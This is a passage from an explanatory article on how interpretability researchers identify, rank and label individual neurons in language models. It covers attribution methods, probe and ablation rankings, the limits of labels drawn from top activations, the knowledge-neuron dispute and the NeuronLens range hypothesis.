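# Single labels, activation ranges and other ways of describing neurons in language models

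## What does it mean to attribute a model's behaviour to a neuron?

A language model is a program that predicts the next piece of a text, computing many thousands of intermediate numbers for each prediction. The units that output these numbers are its neurons, and a neuron's activation is the number it outputs at a given point in a text. Interpretability researchers, who study how trained models work inside, often explain a behaviour by finding the neurons that matter for it and giving each one a label, usually a word or short phrase such as "plural nouns" or "sports news". They also use these labels to edit models, for instance by switching off neurons that they associate with hate speech. The definition of a neuron varies between papers, and different methods for finding the important neurons often produce different lists.

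### Inside a transformer layer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For example, a common tokenizer cuts "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness" (Keller and Eisenmann, *Understanding Large Language Models*, 2026). The model then turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. GPT-2 Large, an older model with 774 million parameters, uses 1,280 numbers per token.

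These vectors pass through a stack of layers, 36 of them in GPT-2 Large. Each layer has two blocks. The attention block moves information between tokens: if "baseball" came earlier in the text, attention can shift the vector for "bat" away from the animal. The feed-forward block, or MLP (multilayer perceptron), works on each token separately. Both blocks add their output to the vector instead of replacing it, and Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running sum the residual stream. For layer $i$,

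$$r^{(i)} = r^{(i-1)} + a^{(i)} + m^{(i)}$$

where $r$ is the residual stream vector, $a$ the attention output and $m$ the MLP output. After the last layer the model converts $r$ into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and then converts the scores into probabilities.

The MLP block multiplies its input $x$ by a matrix to get a longer list of numbers, typically four times as long, so 5,120 in GPT-2 Large. It applies a nonlinear function $\sigma$ to each number separately. One simple choice is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. A second matrix brings the list back down to 1,280 numbers:

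$$h_k = \sigma(w^{\text{in}}_k \cdot x), \qquad m = \sum_k h_k \, w^{\text{out}}_k$$

Each $h_k$ is the activation of one MLP neuron. The vector $w^{\text{in}}_k$ determines which inputs make the activation high, and the neuron adds $w^{\text{out}}_k$, scaled by that activation, to the residual stream. GPT-2 Large has 184,320 of these neurons. Newer models such as Llama also multiply by a second branch at the middle step, but each neuron still has one activation per token.

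### Two things called a neuron

Many papers instead use "neuron" to mean a hidden-state coordinate, one of the 1,280 components of the residual stream vector. *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?* (Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues, 2018), which studied recurrent networks, the predecessors of transformers, defined neurons as the dimensions of a model's internal representation. *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models* (Antverg and Belinkov, 2021) applied the word to the 768 coordinates of a multilingual version of BERT, an early transformer. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (Haider, Rizwan and colleagues, 2025), whose NeuronLens method ties concepts to ranges of activation, also uses the word for hidden-state coordinates. By contrast, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses it for MLP neurons.

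MLP neurons sit in a privileged basis, a coordinate system that the architecture itself singles out because the nonlinearity acts on each neuron's value separately. Suppose two MLP neurons have the values (1, −1) before a ReLU. The ReLU gives (1, 0). If we first rotate the pair by 45 degrees, to about (1.41, 0), the ReLU changes nothing, and rotating back gives (1, −1). Rotating the axes of an MLP layer therefore changes what the model computes. This makes training more likely to align meaningful quantities with individual neurons, but doesn't guarantee it.

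Layers read from and write to the residual stream by matrix multiplication. As Elhage, Nanda and colleagues point out, you can therefore rotate the whole stream, adjust every matrix to match, and get a model with identical behaviour. Coordinate 500 of the rotated stream is a mixture of all the original coordinates. In principle, then, what coordinate 500 represents depends on an arbitrary choice of axes.

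In real models, the axes of the residual stream are not arbitrary, although nothing in the transformer architecture singles them out. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, examined a model with 200 million parameters and found that 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates in a typical layer reached extreme values. They measured this with kurtosis, which describes how heavy a distribution's tails are. Arbitrary axes should give a kurtosis of 3. The model's own axes gave far more, and randomly rotating the same vectors brought the figure back to almost exactly 3. After ruling out other causes, they provisionally attributed the effect to Adam, the standard training algorithm, which rescales the updates to each parameter separately and so treats the axes as special. To test this, Caples and Neuhaus, in *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*,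 trained the same 12-million-parameter model once with Adam and once with plain gradient descent with momentum. Excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) passed 100 with Adam and stayed near 0 without it.

Hidden-state coordinates in Adam-trained models are therefore not interchangeable, but extreme values don't show that each coordinate stands for a concept. The effect may also be weaker in some newer models. *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) describes Muon, an algorithm that adjusts whole weight matrices instead of single parameters. A variant of Muon was used to train the very large model Kimi K2. Such an algorithm should not favour particular axes. However, developers usually still use Adam for the embeddings, which feed directly into the residual stream, so whether the effect is weaker in these models needs to be measured.

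### Attribution and labels

Take the prompt "The parents", which a model should continue with "are", and the variant "The parent", which calls for "is". Arora and colleagues use pairs like this to estimate how much each neuron contributes to the choice of verb. Let $m$ be the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is", and let $v(x)$ and $v(x')$ be a neuron's activations on the two prompts. A simple estimate of its contribution is

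$$\text{Attr}(v) = \big(v(x) - v(x')\big)\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial v}$$

If the activation is 2.5 on "The parents" and 0.5 on "The parent", and each extra unit of activation raises $m$ by 0.3, the attribution is 0.6. This slope can change between the two activations, so practical methods refine the estimate. Integrated gradients, for example, averages the slope over a series of steps from one activation to the other.

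An attribution applies to a given output, or to the average over a given set of prompts. The label "plural subjects" is a much broader claim because it covers every text the model might read. The neuron in the example could be highly active on "parents" because it responds to words for relatives. Its attribution of 0.6 would then still be correct, but the label would be wrong. Conversely, a neuron's activation may closely follow plural nouns even though no later part of the model uses it.

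### Ranking neurons for a concept

To extend attribution from single outputs to concepts, researchers collect texts that belong to a concept $c$, record the activations, and score every neuron. They call the highest-scoring neurons salient.

The simplest score is the mean absolute activation. If $H_c$ is the set of recorded vectors for the concept and $h_j$ the activation of neuron $j$,

$$s_j(c) = \frac{1}{|H_c|} \sum_{h \in H_c} |h_j|$$

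Haider and colleagues call this "max activations", although it is an average. They take absolute values because strongly negative activations also carry information. The formula does not compare activations on one concept with activations on others, so a hidden-state coordinate that averages 8 on sports news and 8 on everything else will outrank one that averages 2 on sports news and 0 elsewhere. The extreme coordinates that the Adam optimizer produces are therefore likely candidates for the top of every concept's list.

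A linear probe does make the comparison. A probe is a small classifier that someone trains to predict the concept from the activations. Dalvi and colleagues trained theirs to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_i \log P_\theta(l_i \mid x_i) + \lambda_1 \lVert\theta\rVert_1 + \lambda_2 \lVert\theta\rVert_2^2$$

where $l_i$ is the correct class of word $x_i$ and $\theta$ holds one weight per neuron and class. The $\lambda_1$ term pushes most weights to zero, and the $\lambda_2$ term spreads weight over groups of neurons that rise and fall together. Neurons then rank by the absolute size of their weight for the class. The probe may, however, learn things that have little to do with the model. On English parts of speech theirs was right 93.5% of the time with activations from a translation model, when simply giving each word its most frequent tag scores 91.6%.

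Antverg and Belinkov proposed a score that needs no classifier, which they named "probeless". They compute the mean vector $q(z)$ for each class $z$ and add up the differences over all pairs of classes:

$$r = \sum_{z, z'} |q(z) - q(z')|$$

A neuron ranks high if its average activation differs a lot between classes. With more than two classes, the formula produces a single list of neurons for the whole attribute, such as tense or emotion, rather than one for each concept.

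They used this score to show that a model does not always use the information a probe can find in a set of its neurons. They changed the top-ranked coordinates and checked whether the model's predicted word changed only in the intended way, for example from "makes" to "made" for tense. A rival ranking, based on a classifier that assumes bell-shaped activations, picked the best small sets of coordinates for prediction but did worse when they intervened. For grammatical number in Spanish, in the last layer of multilingual BERT, changing 140 coordinates from that ranking produced the intended change in 16% of predictions, compared with 40% for 80 coordinates from the probeless ranking.

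How one changes neurons matters as much as which neurons one changes. Ablation means removing a neuron's contribution, usually by setting its activation to zero (neuron masking) or to its average over many texts. Steering means changing activations while the model runs to push its output in a particular direction. In a test on Spanish gender, Antverg and Belinkov set 50 coordinates in an early layer to zero. The model made errors on 1% of words, none of them the intended change, which alone would have suggested that these coordinates did nothing. When the researchers instead shifted the same coordinates towards the average for the other gender, 37% of predictions changed as intended, and the total error rate was 49%.

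Haider and colleagues compared the three rankings on a task where the model sorts short texts by emotion. They masked the top 30% of hidden-state coordinates for one emotion at a time. The figures are percentage-point changes in accuracy.

| Ranking | GPT-2, target emotion | GPT-2, other emotions | Llama-3.2-3B, target emotion | Llama-3.2-3B, other emotions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute activation | −73.5 | −10.3 | −80.5 | −51.1 |
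| Probeless | −52.4 | −8.6 | −75.1 | −75.1 |
| Probe weights | −5.2 | −1.8 | −17.7 | −16.9 |

The researchers chose to rank neurons by mean absolute activation because it suppressed the target emotion most. Part of that advantage comes from the method itself, since setting a large activation to zero is a bigger change than doing the same to a small one. On Llama, the probeless ranking hurt the other emotions exactly as much as the target, which is what we would expect if it gave the same list of neurons for every emotion. The GPT-2 results don't show this pattern.

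Removing neurons can damage abilities that accuracy on one task doesn't measure, so researchers also report perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text. A perplexity of 7 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among seven equally likely tokens. Dalvi and colleagues used perplexity in 2018 to measure how much a language model degraded as they removed neurons.

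### Ranking by deactivation

A more direct approach is to switch off each neuron in turn and rank the neurons by what happens. The obstacle is cost. With 184,320 MLP neurons and 2,000 example sentences, GPT-2 Large would need about 369 million runs. Kavuri, Shroff and Mishra (2025), in *NEAT*, cut this to one run per neuron by compressing the examples into a single "concept vector", the average of the model's last-layer vectors over all tokens and sentences. They feed this vector into the model as if it were the embedding of a token. For neuron $j$ in layer $l$ they then set the outgoing weights to zero and compute

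$$E_{l,j} = \sum_{t \in \mathcal{T}} \left| \log p^{(l,j)}_{\text{mod}}(t) - \log p_{\text{orig}}(t) \right|$$

where $\mathcal{T}$ is a hand-picked list of words for the concept and the two probabilities are those with and without the neuron switched off. The savings come with compromises. A last-layer average is not something the model ever receives as input in normal use. The method also converts the stream at layer $l$ directly into word probabilities and skips the layers in between, so it misses any effect that a neuron has through later layers.

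For gender, Kavuri and colleagues scored neurons by how much more they affected words like "he" and "king" than words like "she" and "queen", or the other way round. They then tested the model on short biographies, where it had to favour masculine or feminine words as the next token. With no neurons switched off, it got 98.4% of the men right. This fell to 69.2% when the top "male" neuron was switched off and to 5.0% when eleven were, while accuracy on women rose from 95.1% to 99.2%. Such large effects from so few neurons are convincing evidence that these neurons raise the probability of masculine words in this setting. They are weaker evidence for the label "male", because the neurons were selected for their effect on gendered words and the test measured gendered words again. The rise for women is almost automatic, since the test only compares the probabilities of the two sets of words.

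The hate-speech experiment provides weaker evidence. After the researchers switched off the top ten neurons, the average probability of the correct last token in ten hateful sentences fell to about 5 in a million. Random guessing among GPT-2's roughly 50,000 tokens would give about 20 in a million. A model that does worse than random guessing has probably lost more than its representation of hate, and the test included no neutral sentences to check this.

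### Polysemanticity and superposition

A neuron is polysemantic if it responds to several concepts that seem unrelated. We can observe this in the neuron's activations, but whether the concepts seem unrelated depends partly on the observer. A neuron that tracks a single quantity may appear polysemantic to someone who has no word for that quantity. Superposition is a hypothesis about the cause of polysemanticity, according to which a model represents more features than it has dimensions. A feature here is a property of the input that the model represents as a direction in its activation space.

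Polysemanticity can arise without superposition. Suppose a model with two units stores "sport" as (1, 1) and "finance" as (1, −1). Each unit responds to both topics, but a rotation by 45 degrees gives each feature its own axis. Three features can't each have their own axis in two dimensions. At best, their directions can be spread 120 degrees apart, and then whenever one feature is active, a reading along either of the others is off by half the active feature's strength. This interference does little harm if the features rarely occur together, which is why superposition could help a model that has to represent many rare features.

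A rotation fixes the two-feature case, but superposition requires a list of more features than there are neurons. Researchers use sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to try to find these features. An SAE is a separate network that learns to rewrite a vector of activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Researchers then label these features instead of the neurons.

### What a faithful description has to predict

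An explanation is faithful if it matches what the model computes, as opposed to what merely correlates with it. Arora and colleagues use a narrower, numerical version for circuits, meaning small sets of units that together account for a behaviour. They replace everything outside the circuit $C$ with its average activation and ask how much of the behaviour is left:

$$\text{Faithfulness}(C) = \frac{\mathbb{E}[m(C)] - \mathbb{E}[m(\varnothing)]}{\mathbb{E}[m(M)] - \mathbb{E}[m(\varnothing)]}$$

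Here $m(M)$ is the score of the full model, for example its preference for "are" over "is", and $m(\varnothing)$ is the score when every unit is set to its average activation. A value of 1 means that the circuit preserves the whole effect. This tests attribution and does not depend on how the neurons are labelled, so a circuit could score 1 even if every neuron in it had the wrong label.

A test of a single neuron's description should check whether it predicts the neuron's activation on texts that weren't used to write it, including texts where the activation should be low. It should also check whether the description predicts how the output changes when someone changes the activation. If "plural subjects" is right for a neuron that promotes plural verbs, its activation should be high on "The parents" and "The cars", and low on "The parent". Lowering the activation after "The parents" should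 move the model from "are" towards "is", and lowering it in a sentence with no plural subject should have almost no effect.

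## Why can a single label for a neuron mislead?

To label a neuron, researchers usually run a large collection of texts through the model, take the few on which the neuron's activation is highest, and write down what they have in common. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, published in 2023, describes how GPT-4 can write these labels, and came with an explanation and a score for every neuron in GPT-2. OpenAI called the explanations imperfect, and several groups have since tried to find out how imperfect such labels are and where the errors come from.

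### What the strongest activations leave out

GPT-4 saw only the five excerpts with the highest activations for each neuron. Those would be enough if most of a neuron's effect on the model came from such inputs. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2024) tested whether this is true, though in ResNet-50, an image network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes, and not in a language model. A neuron here is a channel, a filter that the network applies across the whole image, and its activation is the filter's average output over the image.

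They set one neuron at a time to zero and recorded what changed for each image $x$ in a standard test set. The neuron's impact on that image combines two changes:

$$I_k(x) = \frac{\Delta \text{Acc}_k(x) - \Delta L_k(x)}{2}$$

Here $\Delta \text{Acc}_k$ is the neuron's effect on whether the network classifies the image correctly, and $\Delta L_k$ its effect on the loss, which is high when the network gives the right answer a low probability. Both are fractions of the network's total over all images. Next they sorted the $N$ images from highest to lowest activation and asked how much of the neuron's total impact falls on the top fraction $\beta$. They called this Top Impact:

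$$TI_k(\beta) = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{\beta N} |I_k(x_{(i)})|}{\sum_{i=1}^{N} |I_k(x_{(i)})|}$$

If every image mattered equally, $TI_k(\beta)$ would equal $\beta$. The averages over neurons were as follows.

| Images included, highest activation first | First layer | Last group of layers | All layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 0.03% | 0.05% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Top 0.2% | 0.3% | 2.0% | 1.5% |
| Top 2% | 2.7% | 13.6% | 10.2% |
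| Top 10% | 12.4% | 39.4% | 31.4% |
| Top 50% | 55.2% | 84.6% | 77.5% |

The top 0.2% of images is 100 images, and the test set has 50 images per class. If the network used a neuron for only one class, nearly all of the neuron's effect would therefore come from the top 0.2%. For the average neuron, those images account for only 1.5% of the effect, though that is about seven times what their number would suggest.

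Top Impact sums absolute values, so thousands of small effects on weakly activating images can outweigh a few decisive effects on strongly activating ones. Someone who wants to know when a neuron matters most for a single decision still has good reason to look at its highest activations. But the measurement shows that a label for those activations does not describe most of what the neuron does, and the lower activations can have a different subject. One neuron in the last group of layers responds to snow and skiing at high activations and to dog-like animals at lower ones. Oikarinen and Weng propose describing such neurons with a weighted sum of concepts instead of a single label.

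No one seems to have published the same measurement for a language model. The percentages may not carry over, because a neuron that is close to zero on most tokens could have its effect in far fewer places. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) come closest in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*. They labelled the neurons of a Llama model at the research organisation Transluce, and noticed that a neuron can have a high attribution for some behaviour while its activation is outside the top percentile. Their descriptions might not cover such texts. They gave no figure for how often this happens.

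### The same neuron on different texts

Even a neuron's top activations depend on which texts researchers search. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, ran 624,712 sentences from four sources through BERT. They represented each sentence by the final-layer vector of a marker that BERT places at the start, so the neurons they studied are coordinates of a hidden state.

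The sentences that activated coordinate 221 most strongly had a different theme in each of three sources. Among questions from the website Quora, they were about the meaning of songs, such as Eric Clapton's "Angel". In a Wikipedia-based dataset, they described events and began with a date. In a collection of novels, they described someone taking an object out of a pocket, a coat or a briefcase. A label based on any one source would have seemed well supported but been wrong about the other two.

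To see how common this was, the researchers showed annotators sets of ten sentences without telling them whether the sentences came from the top of a neuron's list or were random. Both annotators saw a pattern in 80% of the sets from neurons and in only 14% of the random sets. Each neuron had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four sources. The researchers also drew random directions in the 768-dimensional space, each a mixture of all the coordinates, and collected the top sentences for each direction. Annotators found patterns in 82% of these sets. A pattern in the top sentences is therefore no evidence that a particular coordinate has a meaning of its own, since arbitrary mixtures of coordinates produce patterns about as often.

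Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion partly to the texts. A simple classifier can tell from a BERT vector which of the four sources a sentence came from, so each source occupies its own region of the space and has its own extreme points in any given direction. BERT also places similar sentences close together. In any direction, the sentence furthest out in a source therefore tends to have neighbours that resemble it, which makes the top ten look like a concept. The researchers checked this by comparing how similar the top sentences were to each other with how similar each was to its nearest neighbours. The match was better for directions where annotators had seen a pattern (0.026 against 0.010), though both values are low on a scale that runs to 1. Some patterns may also have been subjective, since one annotator found 23 patterns in 24 sets and another found 23 in 40.

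A few unusual sentences appeared repeatedly. One, a question about a Snoop Dogg lyric, was in the top ten for 56 of the 768 coordinates. But removing the most unusual 10% of sentences did not eliminate the illusion.

The study did find some meanings that held in all four sources. The researchers divided the sentences into five equal groups by activation and checked whether a word became steadily more or less frequent from one group to the next. By chance, this should happen for 1.7% of neuron-word pairs. It happened for 23% to 30% of pairs within a single source, but for only 1.9% in all four. If the sources were independent, chance would produce that four-way result in fewer than one in ten million pairs. The words that passed most often were ones like "can", "is", "that" and "if", which have little in common with the song titles and historical events that the annotators had picked out.

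BERT's sentence vectors are an unfavourable case for labels. The study did not test MLP neurons, which have a privileged basis, and it checked earlier layers only informally. Its advice to use several sources of text still applies. Choi and colleagues, for example, used a million chat conversations as well as ten billion tokens of web text.

More texts help, but no collection includes every text a model might process. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) treats labelling as machine learning in reverse, a search for a category that matches a fixed neuron rather than for a network that matches fixed categories. Deciding when to trust a label then resembles deciding when a trained classifier will work on new data, and the paper uses this resemblance to derive formal guarantees. Guarantees in learning theory usually assume that the new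 data come from the same source as the old, and coordinate 221 is an example of what can happen when they don't.

### Testing labels on new words and in use

OpenAI scored each explanation by simulation, in which GPT-4 used the explanation to predict the neuron's activation on each token of ten excerpts. Five excerpts came from the top of the neuron's range and five were random. The score was the correlation between the predicted and real activations. About 1,700 of the roughly 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2, scored 0.8 or more. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) put the labels of 300 of these neurons through two harder tests.

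The first test was observational. Another language model, GPT-3.5, listed 20 words or phrases that fit each label and put them into sentences. The researchers counted a neuron as active if its activation was above zero. They measured how often the neuron was active on words that fit its label (precision) and how often the label covered the words on which the neuron was active (recall). Precision averaged 0.64 and recall 0.50. The neuron labelled "days of the week" was active on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and also in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence that named no day.

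The threshold of zero is strict because it counts a faint activation on an unrelated word the same as a strong one. Some of the low recall may come from weak activations, which a label based on the strongest activations was not meant to describe. Weak activations can't explain the error on "Thursday", where the label predicts activation but the neuron does not activate.

How can a label with a score above 0.8 be wrong so often? Huang and colleagues give an example. Suppose a neuron is active only on "2000" and its label reads "the years 2000 and 2001". The five top excerpts all contain "2000", so the label gets them right. The error shows up only if one of the five random excerpts contains "2001". If a fraction $p$ of all excerpts do, the probability of that is

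$$1 - (1-p)^5 \approx 5p$$

The neuron is silent on half of what the label covers, but with one excerpt in a thousand, the scoring procedure would miss this error 99.5% of the time. Among the 300 neurons, the simulation score and the result of the observational test had a slight negative correlation (−0.1). All of these neurons had high scores, so the narrow range may hide a relationship that would appear if lower-scoring neurons were included.

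The second test was an intervention. If a model correctly continues "The year after 2023 is" with 2024, a researcher can run it on "The year after 2000 is", copy the activation of a supposed year neuron, and insert it while the model processes the first prompt. If the neuron represents the year, the answer should change to 2001. Huang and colleagues built tasks like this for numbers, verbs, time expressions and locations, and changed whole groups of neurons at once. They picked the groups by GPT-4's explanations and scores, at random, or by how closely a neuron's activation followed the relevant tokens.

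Except on tasks involving numbers, neurons chosen using GPT-4's explanations did about as well as neurons chosen at random. Choosing neurons by following the tokens directly worked far better, and in the first layer the best 20% of neurons by this measure accounted for 80% of the layer's effect. This method had an advantage because the researchers computed it on the test inputs, but its results show that neurons with the right effects existed and the explanations did not identify them. Huang and colleagues found no task on which changing a single neuron altered the answer in the expected way, although work from 2026 found cases where changing one neuron is enough to flip an answer.

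The wording of labels is also often vague. More than 30% of OpenAI's explanations contain the phrase "related to", as in "mentions of pizza and related food items". It is unclear whether activation on "mozzarella" would count for or against that label. Another label, "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", leaves it unclear whether the neuron should also activate on question marks.

#### Newer automatic labels

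Choi and colleagues improved the search for labels. They described all 458,752 MLP neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and wrote separate descriptions for strongly positive and strongly negative activations, since both occur in this model. One neuron responds to the Pacific Northwest at one end of its range and to phrases like "east coast" and "eastern" at the other. For each description, a fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini wrote 25 candidates, and a second model chose the one that best predicted the activations on held-out texts. Candidates for the same neuron can have very different scores. For a neuron in the last layer, "specific terms related to technical information or official documentation" scored 0.01, while a list of word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB" scored 0.86. The chosen descriptions scored 0.61 on average, slightly better than descriptions by human experts (0.55), and cost about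 five cents per neuron.

But Choi and colleagues still wrote the descriptions from the highest activations. The scoring used the 20 strongest excerpts and five random ones, so it would miss the "2001" error as easily as before. The human comparison has the same limit, because the score depends mainly on the strongest activations and a person gets no credit for describing anything else. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, presented at a 2025 machine-learning conference, goes further, though it studies the learned features of sparse autoencoders, not neurons. One of its scoring methods rates a description by what happens to the model's output when someone changes the feature. This method helps explain some features that descriptions of the input fail to explain.

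### Information that is present and information that is used

A probe can detect information that the model does not use, as the experiments on Spanish showed. Antverg and Belinkov also found that a probe's accuracy is a poor guide to how well it ranks neurons.

Researchers usually use the same probe to rank neurons and to test the ranking. Antverg and Belinkov instead tested each ranking with two probes, a linear one and one that assumes activations follow a bell curve. In more than half of the 156 combinations of language, attribute and layer they tried, one probe, given enough neurons, did better with a random or even a reversed ranking than the other did with its own best ranking. The usual test would have attributed the probe's performance to the ranking. The bell-curve probe succeeded partly by memorising which words belonged to which class. When the researchers gave every word a random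 label, it learned these labels more readily than the linear probe did.

The weak effect of zeroing coordinates for Spanish gender was typical. In most cases the researchers could set about 400 of the 768 coordinates in an early layer to zero without changing the model's output. Sometimes the neurons at the bottom of a ranking had more effect than those at the top. Zeroing likely has little effect because zero is an ordinary value for many of these coordinates, so it doesn't fully remove the information they carry. When the researchers shifted coordinates instead, the probeless ranking usually did best with the fewest neurons, but not always. For English tense in the last layer, the linear probe's ranking reached 51% intended changes with 60 coordinates, against 46% with 30.

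### The dispute over knowledge neurons

The most ambitious labels assign a whole fact to a few neurons. Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, looked for them among BERT's MLP neurons, using prompts like "The capital of Ireland is ___". If $\bar{w}$ is a neuron's activation on the prompt, and $P(w)$ the probability of "Dublin" when someone sets the activation to $w$, their score is

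$$\text{Attr} = \bar{w} \int_0^1 P'(\alpha \bar{w}) \, d\alpha$$

For each prompt, the researchers kept the neurons that scored at least a fifth of the maximum. To remove neurons that respond to the wording, they then kept only those that appeared for most phrasings of the same fact. This left an average of 4.13 neurons per fact, mostly in the top layers.

Setting these neurons to zero lowered the probability of the correct answer by 29% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31%. For neurons that the researchers picked by activation alone, the changes were about 1%. The 29% drop is not fully independent of how the researchers selected the neurons. The integral above equals $P(\bar{w}) - P(0)$, the drop in probability when a neuron is set to zero, so they had selected neurons for having this effect on single prompts before they measured it for the group.

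Their test on new texts is better evidence. They collected sentences from the web that mentioned both halves of a fact, such as Ireland and Dublin, and masked the answer. The average activation of the knowledge neurons was 0.485 on these sentences, 0.019 on sentences that mentioned only the first half, and −0.018 on random sentences.

Niu, Liu and colleagues applied the same method to grammar in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024). They used sentences like "Carl cures those horses", where "that" would be wrong, and found that two neurons in BERT stood out. The first appeared for every pair of a noun with "these" or "those". The second appeared for 93% of pairs with "this" and 75% of pairs with "that". Setting the first neuron to zero made plural words less likely, including "several" and "multiple", which were not used in the search. By the standards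 of the original study, it would be a grammatical-number neuron.

The probability of "scattered" also fell, although "scattered rioting" is grammatical and "rioting" is singular. "Scattered" is more common before plurals. The neuron seems to track which words tend to occur together, and grammatical number is a close but imperfect description of that.

The edits also rarely changed the model's decision. With the neurons switched off, BERT still chose the right word in 94.8% of the pairs where it had been right every time before. In three related tests, accuracy fell by 2.0 to 2.7 percentage points. For facts, Niu and colleagues cite an evaluation on larger models where the method produced the new answer in 1.66% to 47.86% of attempts, depending on the model and the dataset. These results are compatible with the 29% drop in probability that Dai and colleagues measured. If a model gives "Dublin"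 a probability of 0.60, a 29% drop leaves 0.43, which is probably still higher than the probability of any other city.

Another editing method, ROME, changes the weights of an MLP layer and does overturn answers reliably, but Niu and colleagues found that its edits were closely tied to the prompt's wording. When they changed Canada's capital to Rome in GPT-2 XL, the model completed "The capital of Canada is" with "Rome", but still treated Ottawa as the capital of Canada when the sentence began with Ottawa. After another edit, it recommended a lawyer for a toothache and a dentist for tooth pain. Niu and colleagues conclude that MLP layers hold "token expression patterns" rather than knowledge.

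This disagreement is partly about the meaning of "knowledge", which no experiment on neurons will settle, and partly about prediction. The label "this neuron raises the probability of 'Dublin' after prompts about Ireland's capital" fits the results of both groups. The label "this neuron stores the fact that Dublin is the capital of Ireland" also implies predictions about reversed questions and synonyms, and these often failed in the edits that Niu and colleagues tried.

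### Neurons that rank high for many concepts

Haider and colleagues argue more generally against single labels. For each class in five datasets, they took the 30% of hidden-state coordinates in GPT-2 with the highest mean absolute activation. The lists overlapped a great deal. In the film-review dataset IMDB, for example, positive and negative reviews shared more than 60% of their coordinates. They count a neuron as polysemantic if it is salient for more than one concept, and conclude that polysemanticity is widespread even among the most important neurons.

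Two random sets of $k$ neurons from $n$ share $k^2/n$ on average, so some overlap is expected by chance. Antverg and Belinkov calculated that two random lists of 100 coordinates out of 768 would share 13, which showed that the 70 coordinates shared by Spanish and French for grammatical number were well above chance. The version of GPT-2 that Haider and colleagues used also has 768 coordinates, so a top 30% list has about 230, and two random lists would share 69, or 30%. The overlap of about 60% on IMDB is therefore about twice the chance level.

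The overlap above chance doesn't have to come from neurons that represent several concepts either. Coordinates that are large on every input also end up on every list, and Dai and colleagues saw the same effect in BERT's MLP neurons when they selected neurons by activation alone. Facts about different relations then shared 1.92 of about four neurons on average, compared with 0.09 when they selected by attribution. The neurons they selected by activation were almost as active on random sentences (2.24) as on sentences that expressed the fact (2.47), and switching them off made hardly any difference. It would be odd to say that these neurons represent many facts when they were active whatever the input.

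The same explanation may apply to a result in Haider and colleagues' own plots. Coordinates 480 and 675 were in the top 5% for all four classes of a news dataset. If the four lists were independent, only about one model in 200 would be expected to have such a coordinate. For coordinate 480, the activations on the four classes were at least partly separate. For coordinate 675, they overlapped completely, so one can learn almost nothing about the topic from its value.

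Using absolute values can also make neurons look polysemantic. A coordinate might be around +5 on positive reviews and around −5 on negative ones. It would track a single quantity, and "sentiment" would be an excellent label, but it would count as salient for two concepts because its absolute value is high for both classes. Such coordinates are quite plausible because GPT-2 had been fine-tuned to separate these classes.

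A better baseline would be the overlap between two random halves of the reviews. With enough reviews, each coordinate would have almost the same average in both halves, so the two lists should be nearly identical. If that baseline were close to 100%, an overlap of just over 60% when the reviews are split by sentiment would mean that sentiment changes more than a third of the list, which could be evidence that many coordinates are specific to one class.

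Some neurons are polysemantic. The ResNet neuron that responds to both skiing and dogs is clearer evidence of this than any overlap count, because someone looked at what the images showed. According to *NeuronScope* (2026), forcing a single label onto such a neuron produces a vague generalisation that misses the specific patterns. For example, "outdoor scenes" might cover both the ski slopes and many of the dogs, but it would also cover thousands of beaches and forests that the neuron may not respond to.

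## Do different concepts occupy different ranges of a neuron's activation?

A neuron that responds to several concepts would still be easy to interpret if each concept had its own range of activation. For example, a hidden-state coordinate might usually be between 3 and 5 on sports news, between 0 and 2 on business news, and between −4 and −1 on science news. No single label would fit it, but a separate label for each range would describe it well, and we could infer from a value of 4 that the text is about sport. Haider and colleagues think that many neurons in language models behave roughly like this. Their range hypothesis is that a neuron's activations for inputs that share a concept cluster in one range, while its activations for other concepts mostly fall in other ranges.

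Different concepts occupy different ranges of a neuron's activation if the activations for each concept cluster around a typical value and these values are far enough apart to distinguish the concepts. Most of the coordinates in the study do show this clustering, but they would probably show it even if they had nothing to do with the concepts. How well the typical values are separated depends heavily on the model and the task.

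### The distributions in the NeuronLens study

Haider and colleagues sorted texts by class and recorded the activation of each hidden-state coordinate once per text. They used BERT and GPT-2, which were fine-tuned (trained further) on the tasks, and Llama-3.2-3B, which was only given a few worked examples in its prompt. The five datasets were IMDB and SST2 (positive and negative film reviews), Emotions (six emotions), AG-News (four news topics) and DBPedia-14 (14 categories of article).

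The researchers measured activations where differences between classes should be largest. In GPT-2 and Llama, this was at the last token, just before the model names the class. Most of the results come from the second-to-last layer, and by then a model that will output "sports" for one text and "business" for another must have different vectors for the two. For Llama, the researchers also kept only texts that the model had classified correctly, which removes many of those most likely to lie between two classes.

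For each coordinate and class, they then measured how close the activations came to a normal (Gaussian) distribution, the familiar bell curve. Skewness is 0 for a symmetrical distribution, and kurtosis is 3 for a normal one. Their third measure, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, is the largest gap between two cumulative curves:

$$D = \max_x |F(x) - \Phi(x)|$$

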